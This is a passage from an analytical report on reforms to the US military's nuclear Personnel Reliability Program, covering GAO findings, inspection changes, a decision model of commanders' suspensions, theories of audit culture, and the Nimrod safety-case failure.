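Some elements are also easier to check than others. A clerk can confirm citizenship, a clearance or the date of an interview from a record. Character is much harder to confirm, and so is the quality of daily observation, since a supervisor may see someone every day and notice very little. A unit could therefore have good evidence for seven of the nine elements and know almost nothing about the two that best indicate whether a person is reliable now.

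### A central office for file reviews

In October 2015 the Air Force began to move the first review of newcomers' files from the commander of the unit they were leaving to a central office in its Personnel Center. The office examines medical, security and personnel records and makes a recommendation to the commander of the nuclear unit, who still interviews the person and decides.

The office would need 16 people for work that had taken the equivalent of 50 across the service, according to Hoachlander, in *AFPC opens administrative qualification cell for nuclear enterprise*, an Air Force news article. That would save about 68,000 hours a year, at 2,000 hours per person. This was a forecast by the office's designers, made when it had just opened.

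The earlier workload casts further doubt on the Air Force's figure of 38,000 hours for the entire program in 2012. Fifty people work about 100,000 hours a year, more than two and a half times that figure, and the file review was only one part of the program. The work is unlikely to have grown that much in three years, so the two figures probably measure different things. It remains uncertain how many hours it took to run PRP before the reforms.

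The Air Force planned to have the office fully running by May 2016. When GAO reported in October 2017, the office was helping every major command but was not yet working with every PRP unit. Officials told GAO that reviews were faster and commanders had less paperwork, but GAO gave no figures for either.

The more important benefit should go to the receiving units, some of which had been rejecting up to half of the people assigned to them. If the central office finds a disqualifying problem before someone moves, the Air Force can send someone else. The share of newcomers whom commanders still reject on arrival would therefore be a good test of the office, and units could easily measure it.

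Under central review, if the 16 reviewers share a mistaken idea of what counts as a serious problem, they will apply it to the whole Air Force. When hundreds of commanders reviewed files separately, some were too strict and others too lenient, so their mistakes partly canceled out.

The Air Force also stopped the extra file reviews that some commands did when people moved directly from one PRP position to another. Its rules had never required these reviews, and the people had been under observation throughout.

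### Guards leave the program

In February 2016 the Air Force stopped using PRP for its security forces and now certifies them only under Arming and Use of Force. It added a chapter to that standard with procedures for assessing guards against each of the nine elements. In principle, this removed the risk that assessors using a weapons standard would overlook problems such as debt.

The main benefit was flexibility in assigning guards. Air Force officials told GAO they had struggled to find enough guards who qualified under both standards. With a single standard for all guards, the service could send experienced people from other bases straight to nuclear posts. The Navy and Army kept their guards in PRP because they had no such shortage. Navy and Marine guards usually arrive at the two Navy nuclear facilities directly from training and seldom return to nuclear security. The Army's few nuclear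 guards all work at one site.

The Air Force had first tried the new standard at six bases, four of them nuclear. It concluded that the standard covered the nine elements, simplified monitoring for commanders and held guards to stricter requirements for armed duty. The trial was useful for finding gaps in the instructions before they applied everywhere. But the Air Force was assessing its own rules, and GAO's account mentions no comparison of the guards' later conduct under the old and new standards.

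The number of people certified under PRP fell from about 17,000 in November 2014 to 10,603 at the end of 2016. The Air Force accounted for 5,919 of them, about half its 2012 number, and the departure of the guards probably explains most of the fall.

But Arming and Use of Force applies to all Air Force security troops, including those at bases without nuclear weapons, and 36,464 of them held certification at the end of 2016. The two programs together covered 47,067 people, nearly three times as many as PRP had covered two years earlier. The reform reduced the work of nuclear units, but commanders of guards at non-nuclear bases reported slightly more administrative work. They still liked the change overall, partly because clinicians now told them more about whether an airman should be armed.

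### The second look at 3,167 guards

Under the new system, guards who had earlier failed PRP could not be certified to carry a weapon until they regained their eligibility, even though many could still have worked at bases without nuclear weapons. Anyone who failed to certify had to retrain for another job or leave the Air Force.

In early 2016 the service reviewed 3,167 security troops whom commanders had decertified or disqualified. It found 2,628 of them (83 percent) eligible and the other 539 ineligible. The career field then received more recruits than usual to replace the people it was losing.

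The reviewers were deciding whether each guard was eligible in 2016, not whether an earlier commander had been right to remove him. Their results therefore don't show that the original decisions were often wrong, despite years of complaints that commanders were too cautious. GAO notes that some guards had had medical problems that later healed. For example, a commander could have been right to remove a guard with a serious back injury in 2012, and the reviewers could have been right to clear him four years later. The rules also allow someone to return after treatment for alcoholism and a year of aftercare.

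In other cases the rules had changed. GAO gives the example of poor job performance after hypnosis, which had once been a possible ground for disqualification but no longer was. A commander who had correctly applied the old rule would now appear to have made a mistake.

The group was probably not typical of everyone who had failed PRP, either. It included only people still in the security forces, so it would have left out guards the Air Force had already discharged for drug use or serious crimes. Guards with milder cases were more likely to remain in the forces and to pass.

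Reviewers would also have felt pressure to approve doubtful cases, because the Air Force was short of nuclear guards and an unfavorable decision would now end a person's career in security, when previously it had only kept the person away from nuclear weapons. That doesn't mean they cleared unfit people.

Some of the original decisions were surely wrong, given what the Defense Science Board and the 2014 reviewers had heard about commanders removing people to avoid risk. But GAO's report doesn't separate the guards who should never have failed from those whose problems had since ended or who benefited from a rule change, so the true error rate could be far below 83 percent.

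The 2,628 guards would also make a good test of the newer decisions. Suppose 3 percent of ordinary guards lose their certification each year. If the reinstated guards were equally reliable, about 79 of them would lose it in a year. If their rate were 5 percent, about 131 would. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would work only if commanders treated both groups alike, and a commander who knows that a guard once failed PRP may watch him more closely.

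### Inspections that start with questions

The Joint Staff changed the inspection rules in stages, beginning with a new edition in November 2014. By March 2017 the services were to inspect each nuclear unit every 24 months instead of every 18. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also stopped inspecting units jointly with the services, so an Air Force unit no longer has two teams checking the same things at once.

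The larger change is that inspectors now examine PRP by observing, interviewing people and talking through scenarios, instead of starting with the files. For example, an inspector might ask a squadron's PRP monitor what she would do if a technician mentioned taking a new sleeping pill on the morning of a shift. A good answer would cover whom she would tell, how soon, and who would decide whether the technician could work. Air Force inspectors turn to the records only if the answers show that people do not know the procedures.

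This is a better test than checking the color of the ink on a form, because it shows whether people understand what to do with information about reliability, and units can't prepare for it as easily by perfecting old files. Officials at one recently inspected nuclear wing told GAO that inspectors had become less adversarial and that people felt more comfortable admitting problems and mistakes. If that is generally true, it may be the reform's most valuable effect, because the program depends on what people are willing to tell their commanders.

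But people who know the procedure don't always follow it. The officers who cheated at Malmstrom in 2013 presumably knew that they had to report misconduct and could have told an inspector so. A commander can also explain correctly how to weigh an old drunk-driving conviction and then approve a candidate without reading the file.

Air Force inspectors open the files only where the interviews go badly, so a unit whose staff are articulate and well rehearsed may never have its decisions examined. GAO found the unexplained certifications of 1992 by sampling folders at random, and interviews alone might not have revealed them.

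The Navy partly avoids this weakness. Its inspectors, too, open more records when interviews reveal gaps, but they also review a sample of health records from people who recently joined or returned to the program, to assess how well the new inspections are working. A sample can be informative even if it is far smaller than the hundreds of files that inspectors used to read. If 5 percent of a unit's decisions were faulty, a random sample of 20 files would have about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance, provided the unit has many more files than that.

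A sample doesn't have to bring back the old habits if inspectors look for patterns in it and don't penalize a unit for a single disputed judgment. They would also need to ask why a decision was made, since a fully signed file can still record a poor decision.

### What GAO established in 2017

Between July 2016 and August 2017, GAO's auditors compared old and new rules, read training materials and interviewed officials. They concluded that the department had acted on the 17 recommendations from 2014 that concerned reliability programs. The audit also showed that implementation was uneven. For instance, the Army did not expect to issue its new manual until early 2018.

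GAO's evidence on the effects of the reform was much weaker. It consisted mostly of comments, nearly all favorable, from officials who ran the new system or worked under it. These officials knew the system well, and their accounts fit the problems that reviewers had described for a decade. But they had less paperwork and fewer inspections than before, so they would probably have welcomed the changes whether or not commanders were judging people any better.

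GAO did not repeat its 1992 file review, and its report has no figures on suspensions, missed problems or time away from duty. Air Force officials said they had not yet reviewed how well the new standard for guards was working and were waiting for enough data before changing the rules again. They were also preparing a broader assessment of the health of their nuclear forces, with a first summary due in September or October 2017, around the time GAO published its report.

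The department formally tracked the results of the 2014 recommendations, which the Pentagon's cost assessment office had divided into 247 items with 389 measures of progress. By April 2017, senior officials had closed 77 of the items, each after the office had assessed it using measures of results. They closed the item on PRP inspections in December 2016.

That was very early to know whether the new inspections worked. With one inspection every two years, many units would have had at most one by then. The cost assessment office expected measurable improvements in the nuclear forces to take about three years, and thought it would take 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and learn whether they had worked. Officials working on separate recommendations for nuclear command and control warned GAO that closing items quickly could leave the underlying problems unsolved.

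GAO's two recommendations in 2017 were that the department record the risks of carrying out the 2014 recommendations, and that it set measures and milestones for the command-and-control work. According to GAO, the department did both in 2018. Neither recommendation called for a test of whether the simplified PRP still identified unreliable people.

### LSD at F.E. Warren

News reports in 2018 described LSD use among security troops at F.E. Warren, a missile base in Wyoming. The Air Force had moved its guards from PRP to Arming and Use of Force in February 2016, so the case can test the reform only if some of the LSD use happened after that date, under the new standard alone. PRP still covered guards who took the drug earlier.

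In either case, a change in standards is unlikely to have been the cause. LSD was illegal throughout, and PRP's lifetime ban for using drugs that could cause flashbacks plainly covers it. But the ban can't be applied until somebody discovers the drug use, and the guards most likely to know about it were those using LSD or their friends.

Drug tests would not have helped much unless they were frequent, because LSD leaves the body within days. If a urine test could detect it for three days after use, a guard who took it ten times a year would have about an 8 percent chance of failing one randomly timed test, assuming the laboratory tested for LSD. Testing may still deter people who don't know these odds.

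The case does show the limits of officials' accounts. F.E. Warren's 90th Missile Wing is the only nuclear wing on GAO's list of offices interviewed for the 2017 report, so the praise for less adversarial inspections probably came from the same base. That praise could still be accurate, because people may have been more willing to admit mistakes to inspectors even while some of the guards hid their drug use.

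### GAO returns to the security forces in 2021

In August 2021 GAO examined what the department had done about 42 of the 2014 recommendations that affected nuclear security forces. Their subjects included staffing, careers and the guards' work, so the report is much more about the condition of the forces than about PRP decisions. GAO interviewed leaders and ordinary guards separately at nuclear bases in the United States, which made it easier for junior people to speak freely.

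The department used surveys of morale and working conditions as a key measure of progress on many of these recommendations. GAO found data entry errors, missing data and low response rates in the survey data from 2014 to 2019, and concluded that the data were too unreliable to show progress.

Low response rates are a particular problem because the people who don't answer may differ from those who do. If 30 percent of a squadron responds and two-thirds of those are satisfied, the satisfied share of the whole squadron could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent, depending on what the rest think. A change from one year to the next might then reflect a change in who answered rather than a change in morale.

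Later Air Force reviews had suggested other measures, but the department had not reconsidered the ones it first chose. GAO concluded that the department could not effectively measure progress or tell whether its actions had solved the underlying problems. The department agreed to GAO's four recommendations, including one that its components reassess their measures.

Better morale surveys would still be weak evidence of reliability, because a squadron with high morale can have a drug problem. But morale is comparatively easy to measure, since the department can ask people about it. If the department could not collect dependable data on morale in the six years after the reviews, it was unlikely to have better evidence on how many unfit people commanders had missed, which is harder to observe.

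### The 2024 Air Force manual

The Department of the Air Force reissued its PRP manual in April 2024, with the stated aim of making reliability decisions simpler and more efficient. The new edition keeps several gains from the reform. Lower-level units may not supplement the manual, and commanders may not use PRP to remove people solely for "risk avoidance". When someone moves directly from one PRP job to another under new officials, the new unit reviews only the period since that person last performed nuclear duty.

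The rules on medical care are also much closer to what the 2014 reviewers wanted. Under the 2024 manual, the sergeant who sees an eye doctor in town must tell her unit about any treatment, on or off base, that may affect her reliability. If a clinic prescribes a sedating drug that could cloud her judgment, medical staff must immediately notify the commander, who decides whether to suspend her. The rules do not call for suspending her simply because the appointment was off base.

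At the same time, the Air Force has added many procedures. All military personnel in PRP, and all those certified under Arming and Use of Force, must take a drug test every calendar year. Officials and monitors need refresher training at least every 15 months. Medical staff must review a questionnaire from each person within five working days. Personnel offices track people with letter codes, including one for people away for more than 60 days and another for reservists who have gone more than 75 days without nuclear duty.

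Most of these steps have an obvious purpose, and the Pentagon lets each service decide how much drug testing to do. But a permitted procedure is hard to distinguish from a forbidden requirement, because a mandatory form feels like a requirement to the person filling it in, even if it is officially a procedure. The Department of the Air Force's edition of the rules grew from 62 pages in 2018 to 68 in 2024. Both editions include the Pentagon's text, which takes up 42 pages when published separately. Page counts are a crude measure of workload, and the 2024 edition also had to cover the new Space Force, but the increase suggests that the rules are no longer getting shorter.

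One addition could discourage people from reporting their own problems. When a commander suspends someone, the base's information protection office must now be told, and it decides whether to report the matter to the counter-insider threat program. This could help if, for example, a technician's debts were part of a larger security concern. But a technician whose marriage is collapsing may hesitate to tell her commander if a temporary suspension could get her reported to a program that looks for spies and saboteurs.

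The manual is weak evidence of what happens on the bases, because units had ignored reasonable written rules in 2012 and 2014. A more informative check would be to ask a few bases how many people they suspended last year after off-base appointments, how long each suspension lasted, and how often the clinic found a problem.

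## How checking for reliability turned into checking paperwork

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) gradually became focused on record-keeping, though nobody intended this. Paperwork grew because inspectors, clinicians and commanders mostly responded sensibly to what other people could see and punish. This account is based largely on what commanders and monitors told review panels between 2010 and 2014.

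### What an inspector can see

A missing form is easy to find and hard to dispute, while a careless decision can go unnoticed for years. Suppose one candidate in 200 is unfit and a commander certifies 100 people without assessing them. There is about a 60 percent chance that all 100 are fit, in which case his record will look as good as a careful colleague's.

Inspectors tried to assess decisions, but mostly from the files. In their 2014 independent review, released by the Department of Defense, Welch and Harvey described inspectors who called a procedure improper based on what they thought a directive's author had intended, regardless of its wording. A commander who followed the text exactly could still receive a bad finding, so he had a reason to do more than it required.

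The penalties were also one-sided. A finding went into a report that the commander's superiors would read, but people outside the unit usually didn't notice when a healthy technician lost a shift. A whole wing or submarine could fail an inspection because of one person's mistake and one inspector's judgment. According to GAO, a unit rated unsatisfactory could lose its authority to conduct nuclear operations.

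This made even rare objections dangerous. The European squadron had 142 people in the program. If inspectors had a 1 percent chance of objecting to each file, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be about 76 percent. Cutting the chance per file to 0.1 percent would lower that to 13 percent. A commander who feared a single finding therefore had good reason to pursue nearly perfect files.

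### How extra steps became requirements

After a failed inspection or an embarrassing incident, staffs often added a procedure to prevent a repeat. According to Welch and Harvey, headquarters were more likely to add instructions than to filter out unimportant ones. Instructions from many offices came together only when they reached the wing or submarine commander, who could not comply with all of them.

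Clinics and units added their own precautions, such as clearing every patient who had seen a dentist in town. Each precaution created another document that could be missing. If a base normally cleared people after dental appointments, an inspector could ask why one file had no clearance, even though the Pentagon had never required one. The Defense Science Board observed in 2010 that other bases read the resulting reports and copied the practice.

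This probably also explains why so much of the work concerned medicine. Welch and Harvey wrote that PRP had once covered the full range of stresses in a person's life, including money, family and career, but had come to focus on medical records. Clinics date and sign their entries, so an inspector can read them from beginning to end, but there is no comparable file on problems in a marriage.

Some commanders came to like the arrangement. A commander who suspends a technician because a procedure requires it can point to the procedure if anyone complains, instead of having to defend his own judgment. Welch and Harvey thought too many leaders preferred burdensome processes because these relieved them of responsibility. But the processes also restricted commanders. One missile squadron commander said, "We are told what we are allowed to do," and he needed permission for everything else.

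Commanders admitted the fear of inspectors, but the claim that leaders came to prefer such rules is the reviewers' judgment. Nobody followed a single base over the years to see whether the changes happened in this order.

### A commander's choice in numbers

A simple model can show how a modest inspection penalty could lead a commander to suspend everyone. Let *p* be the chance that a person is unfit, *L* the harm if an unfit person stays on duty, and *c* the cost of suspending a fit person. Let *q* be the chance that an inspector objects to keeping the person, and *K* the penalty to the commander if that happens. The commander suspends when

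*pL* + *qK* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

The left side is the expected cost of keeping the person on duty, and the right side is the expected cost of a suspension. Rearranging gives the threshold above which he suspends:

*p* > (*c* − *qK*) / (*L* + *c*).

All the numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation, with *L* = 1,000 | *c* | *q* | *K* | Suspend if the chance of unfitness is above |
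|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 5 | 0 | – | 0.5% |
| Inspector rarely objects | 5 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Inspector often objects | 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 0% (everyone) |
| Inspector often objects, unit short of people | 15 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5% |

In the third row, the expected penalty is 10 and the loss from a needless suspension is only 5, so the commander suspends even someone he is certain is fit.

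Suppose 1,000 people have each seen a doctor, and ten of them have a 5 percent chance of being unfit while the other 990 have a 0.1 percent chance. Without an inspector, the commander suspends the ten, and the expected total of harm and lost work is about 1,040. With the inspector in the third row, the commander suspends all 1,000, though the inspector's penalty gives him no information about who is unfit, and the total rises to about 4,990.

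An accident with a nuclear weapon would be so terrible that *L* should arguably be far larger, but a larger *L* also raises *c*, because the colleagues who cover for a suspended person work with nuclear weapons too. If *L* were 10,000 and *c* stayed at 5, the threshold would fall to 0.05 percent, and suspending all 1,000 would be the right choice even without an inspector. But if the colleagues' fatigue adds a 0.1 percent chance of the same harm, *c* rises from 5 to 15. The threshold is then 0.15 percent, and the 990 routine patients should stay at work.

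The argument about caution therefore turns on whether a suspension removes more risk than it creates, and a very large *L* increases both amounts.

In this model, strict inspections do harm when inspectors are as likely to object to a routine case as to a doubtful one. If they objected to 10 percent of doubtful cases but one in a thousand routine ones, the expected penalty for keeping a routine patient on duty would be 0.1, and the commander would treat those patients almost exactly as he would without an inspector.

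Removing the inspector might not be enough to end excessive suspensions, either. In the model, the commander feels the full burden of a suspension, but in practice much of it falls on the people who work the extra shifts. If he feels only a tenth of it, his threshold without any inspector is 0.05 percent, and he again suspends all 1,000. Most commanders would feel more than a tenth, because they need people to do the work.

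### Theories of auditing and bureaucracy

Scholars have described similar problems in universities, hospitals and companies. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argued that audits impose their own values on the organizations they examine, often with unintended harmful effects. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) acknowledges that critics questioned the mechanism. Power's fullest answer is a model of the audit trail, the records that let an outsider trace a reported result back to the work behind it.

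Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that organizations change themselves so that others can audit them. Staff who repeatedly produce the records come to treat them as the facts of performance, even if they know that the records distort it. They then start keeping such records in areas where nobody had demanded them. The clinics and units that invented their own checks closely match this pattern.

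Power's theory and the decision model predict different outcomes after inspectors change their methods. If fear of inspectors drives the extra checks, units should drop them once inspectors stop looking for them, but if the checks have become a habit, many should survive. Welch and Harvey found in 2014 that the checks had persisted, but that can't settle the question because the Pentagon had relaxed its rules while inspectors were still reading the files. Inspectors later stopped starting with the files, so the years since then offer a better test. Counts of suspensions after routine appointments would help decide between the two explanations.

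Power doesn't think audits always do damage. A record can draw attention to something valuable that people would otherwise neglect. In the PRP, for example, the written reasons that GAO found missing in 1992 would have been useful.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organizations adopt the formal procedures society considers proper, whether or not these improve the work, because doing so brings legitimacy and protects them from accusations of negligence. To keep the procedures from interfering with daily work, organizations let actual practice differ from the formal structure and rely on confidence and good faith instead of close inspection.

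The part about negligence describes PRP well, but the rest does not, because inspectors checked closely and the procedures kept qualified people away from their daily work. The gap in PRP was between the files and people's actual reliability, as with the certified officers who cheated at Malmstrom.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more others will distort both the measure and the activity behind it. A count of errors in PRP files may be a fair sign of a unit's care until careers depend on it. Commanders can then lower the count without learning anything more about their people. People in the program also caused some of the distortion, since technicians could keep their files clean by avoiding the doctor.

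Welch and Harvey found an even clearer example in the tests taken by sailors who run the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants. The sailors said outside organizations would conclude the tests were not rigorous if too many people passed. Their units therefore kept the average score and failure rate where they wanted them by making the questions harder. Sailors had to memorize checklists they should never perform from memory, and the scores became a worse guide to who could stand watch safely.

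### False reports in the Army

The closest comparison from another part of the military is *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study by two retired officers at the Army War College. Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, about how they coped with more requirements than they could meet. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 training days a year. In 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish everything required of them in the cycle of preparing to deploy.

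Officers could rarely admit this, so they reported that they had done the work. One captain recalled that a squad of nine would have its smartest member take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit met its quarterly requirement for training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around the radio and telling them not to touch girls. The people who received the reports often knew they were unreliable, and a staff officer at the Pentagon said, "We don't trust our compliance data."

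Wong and Gerras attribute much of this to "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counseling session that never took place, but after many such signatures it feels like routine paperwork. Ticking a box also feels less like lying than telling a superior something false in person.

The study is good evidence that these practices existed and of how officers justified them. It can't show how common they were, because it did not use a statistical sample and most officers admitted to false reporting only after some time and further questions. It also covered the Army in general and did not examine PRP.

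The comparison suggests that the form box-checking takes depends on how closely someone verifies the records. Many of the Army reports were easy to invent because nobody was likely to verify them. Inspectors did verify PRP records, and Welch and Harvey complained that units actually carried out the extra reviews and suspensions, which was a heavy burden. Closer inspection can reduce false reports, but it can also make people do more useless work.

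### Other explanations

**Understaffing.** Welch and Harvey described a unit that, on paper, had nearly 100 percent of the people it was supposed to have, but only 40 percent of the experienced technicians and supervisors, and 140 percent of the apprentices. Such a shortage makes every suspension harder to absorb, so it should make commanders more reluctant to suspend people. The Air Force major who kept three disturbed guards on duty in the 1960s showed that reluctance. But by 2010, short-staffed units were suspending people for routine dental work, so commanders must have been under stronger pressure to suspend.

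Understaffing may still have contributed. A supervisor who works 14 hours a day has less time to get to know his apprentices, and may rely on their files instead. Suspensions also made the shortages worse, so the problem caused some of the understaffing.

The 2007 flight from Minot was followed by another scare in March 2008, when officials discovered that the military had mistakenly shipped nuclear-related materials to Taiwan. A service secretary and a chief of staff eventually resigned as a result. In the model, events like these raise *K*, and the extra inspections that followed raise *q*. Welch and Harvey agreed that the Air Force's focus on inspections had accelerated from then on.

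But complaints about PRP began before the 2007 flight, so the fear that followed it is better seen as part of the same process than as a competing explanation.

Timid leaders were probably not the main reason the unnecessary practices persisted, although Welch and Harvey held leaders directly responsible for a climate of fear. If they had been, some bolder commanders should have ended the practices, but the reviewers found none who had. Perhaps the services had promoted only cautious people, but then the system of rewards was still at fault. Wong and Gerras warn that senior officers can blame false reports on "weak" leaders and so avoid examining their own demands.

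Leadership is a more convincing explanation at higher levels. A squadron commander could not change how often inspectors came or what they counted as a failure, but the Joint Staff could, and did after 2014.

### The submarine crews

The Navy's missile submarines offer a rough comparison because their crews worked under the same Pentagon directive as the Air Force. Welch and Harvey judged the Navy's approach to PRP more reasonable for operational submarine crews. But sailors and Marines who guarded or maintained weapons on shore had the same frustrations as airmen, for the same reasons.

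The Pentagon's rules therefore can't be the whole cause, since they applied to the submarine crews too. Factors peculiar to the Air Force, including its fear after 2007, can't be the whole cause either, since Navy bases also had the trouble. That leaves differences between life on a submarine and life on a base.

Several reasons are plausible, though Welch and Harvey did not test them or offer their own. On patrol, a captain lives close to his crew and sees how they behave when tired or upset, which gives him better information than any file could. Nobody leaves to see a dentist in town, which removes the most common reason for a needless suspension. A captain at sea also can't easily replace a missile technician, so suspending one does more harm. In the model, the captain has a better estimate of *p* and a higher *c*.

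Inspections may have differed too. According to GAO, Navy inspectors accepted the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's results and added only Navy-specific items, while Air Force inspectors re-examined items the agency had already checked. This could have made inspections easier for the Navy, but GAO doesn't say that submarines and shore units differed in this respect.

Organization is a weaker explanation. One Navy office has been responsible for the submarines' missile systems for about fifty years, and Welch and Harvey thought the submarine force had a more coherent structure than the Air Force. But that office also supports the weapons maintained at the shore facilities, where the frustrations were as bad as in the Air Force.

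The comparison rests on very little evidence. The review included visits to two missile submarines, but the judgment about the crews takes up only part of one sentence, and there are no figures for suspensions. Elsewhere, Welch and Harvey wrote that the procedures for medical appointments applied to everyone up to a submarine's commander, so the crews' advantage may have been limited to their time at sea.

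Accounts of the shore units also conflict. In 2017, Navy officials told GAO that they had not faced administrative burdens with their security forces. The reforms may have solved the problem by then. But for the Navy and Marine Corps, GAO lists interviews only with headquarters and program offices, where officials may have known less about the burden than the guards did.

More reasonable treatment also doesn't show that the captains judged people better. Metcalf and Drizpaul both served on missile submarines, although they committed their crimes about 25 years before the review. The story of the propulsion tests also suggests that submariners could chase a score like anyone else. A useful follow-up would compare how often, and why, the same sailors lost duty time at sea and on shore.

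### Discretion and the problem of 1992

Returning decisions to commanders could bring back the inconsistency that worried GAO in 1992. Two commanders might both suspend anyone they think has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being unfit. If one estimated a technician's chance at 0.3 percent and the other at 0.8 percent, the first would keep her and the second would suspend her.

The Army study suggests that such disagreements are common. Officers told Wong and Gerras they could tell which requirements were trivial, but they disagreed about which ones were. Some thought it acceptable not to report an accidental weapon discharge. Others, particularly in the combat arms, considered such a discharge a serious breach of discipline that they had a duty to report.

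Inconsistent decisions may still be much better than suspending everyone, a policy that is perfectly consistent. In the model of 1,000 people, with *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 5, suppose that commanders left to their own judgment overlook three of the ten doubtful people and needlessly suspend 5 percent of the rest. The expected cost is about 1,370, compared with 1,040 for perfect decisions and 4,990 for suspending everyone.

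That comparison assumes fairly good judgment, and an average can hide a single very lenient commander whose unit accounts for most of the risk. Inconsistency is also unfair, and a technician who loses her duties for something her friend's commander ignored may report less next time.

Some of this is avoidable without going back to spotless files. In both 1992 and the Army study, much of the difficulty was that officers used their discretion without recording their reasons. One captain worried that officers were "all setting a different standard" and could not talk about it. Commanders could write a few sentences explaining each close case, whichever way they decided, and compare their reasoning with other commanders'.

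Inspectors could also question needless suspensions. If they were as likely to object to a needless suspension as to a doubtful return to duty, and the penalties were equal, the commander's two risks of being penalized would cancel out and his or her threshold would return to 0.5 percent. A needless suspension, such as three days after a routine dental filling, is about as easy to spot in the records as a missing form.

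## Aircraft certification that became paperwork: Nimrod and the 737 MAX

Technicians in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) could keep a clean file by avoiding the doctor. Aircraft certification can also turn into a check of documents, even though an aircraft can't hide a fault on purpose. Investigators of the British Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX found that people had approved dangerous designs without reading the safety analysis or without fully understanding it.

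### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 refueled in the air at the start of a mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance, a safety consultancy, reports in *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* that eleven minutes later the crew received warnings of fire and smoke. They could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no system to put it out. The last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterward the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

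The Defence Secretary ordered an independent review, led by the aviation barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blamed design flaws from three periods. The manufacturer fitted a duct for very hot air in about 1969, extended the hot ducting in about 1979 and added permanent refueling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on the duct.

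### Writing the Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It lists the hazards, the estimated likelihood and severity of each, and the measures that control them. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. A good safety case includes the reasons for a decision, which GAO could not find in PRP folders in 1992.

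Three organizations produced and approved the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005.

| Organization | Its job | What Haddon-Cave concluded |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not disclose this at the handover |
| Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry office in charge of the aircraft | Manage the work and settle the remaining risks | Did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed off the work |
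| QinetiQ, a defense technology company | Give independent advice | Signed off without having read any of BAE's reports |

Some hazards were both open and unclassified, so the two percentages overlap, and between 40 and 70 percent of hazards had at least one of these labels. Anyone who read BAE's reports carefully should have noticed a gap that large.

BAE's managers gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the task was complete. Haddon-Cave concluded that the managers had deliberately concealed how many hazards remained, and said this raised questions about the company's ethical culture. But the ministry's team and QinetiQ were there to check BAE's work, and could have discovered the problem by doing so.

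The fire risk from the hot duct was listed as Hazard H73, open and unclassified. BAE's engineers had identified the danger but not properly assessed it. The Project Team later rated it "Tolerable" on grounds that Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. This was worse than leaving the hazard open, because a later reader would have taken the rating to mean that somebody had investigated it.

Haddon-Cave held that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. This is plausible because the hazard already had a number and the analysts only had to finish assessing it. They did not need to predict exactly where the fuel would come from, since any leak onto the duct was dangerous. However, such claims are easier to make in hindsight, and the ministry would still have had to pay for a repair or stop refueling Nimrods in the air.

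### "Safe anyway"

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption changed how they saw unfinished items, because an engineer who already believes an aircraft is safe will treat an open hazard as a gap in the paperwork that somebody can fill later, rather than as a possible fatal flaw to investigate.

A long record of safe flying is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose a flaw destroys one aircraft in every 100,000 flights. A fleet with that flaw would still have about a 61 percent chance of making 50,000 flights without losing an aircraft to it.

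The Nimrod's 30-year record was weaker evidence than that because the aircraft and its use had changed. The permanent refueling equipment was only about half as old as the fleet. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the RAF also flew its Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s. Many of the 30 years were therefore little guide to the risk in 2006.

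The record also contained warnings. In the 1970s and 1980s, crews and engineers came to accept fuel leaks as normal. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Nobody considered what the rupture meant for the fleet or the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

Haddon-Cave described many military safety cases as "archaeological" exercises, in which consultants dug up decades-old design documents to show that an aircraft was safe. The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were the people most likely to know where the aircraft leaked, but they had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

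Budget cuts probably contributed too. The ministry's logistics organization was trying to reduce its output costs by 20 percent in five years. Aerossurance reported that a former senior officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The effect of the cuts is hard to separate from that of complacency, because either overwork or complacency could lead a team to leave the same hazards open.

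Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. But he also criticized ten individuals and accused the safety case's producers of incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable when properly used and wanted to keep them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. A Risk Case would only have to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the British legal standard that requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

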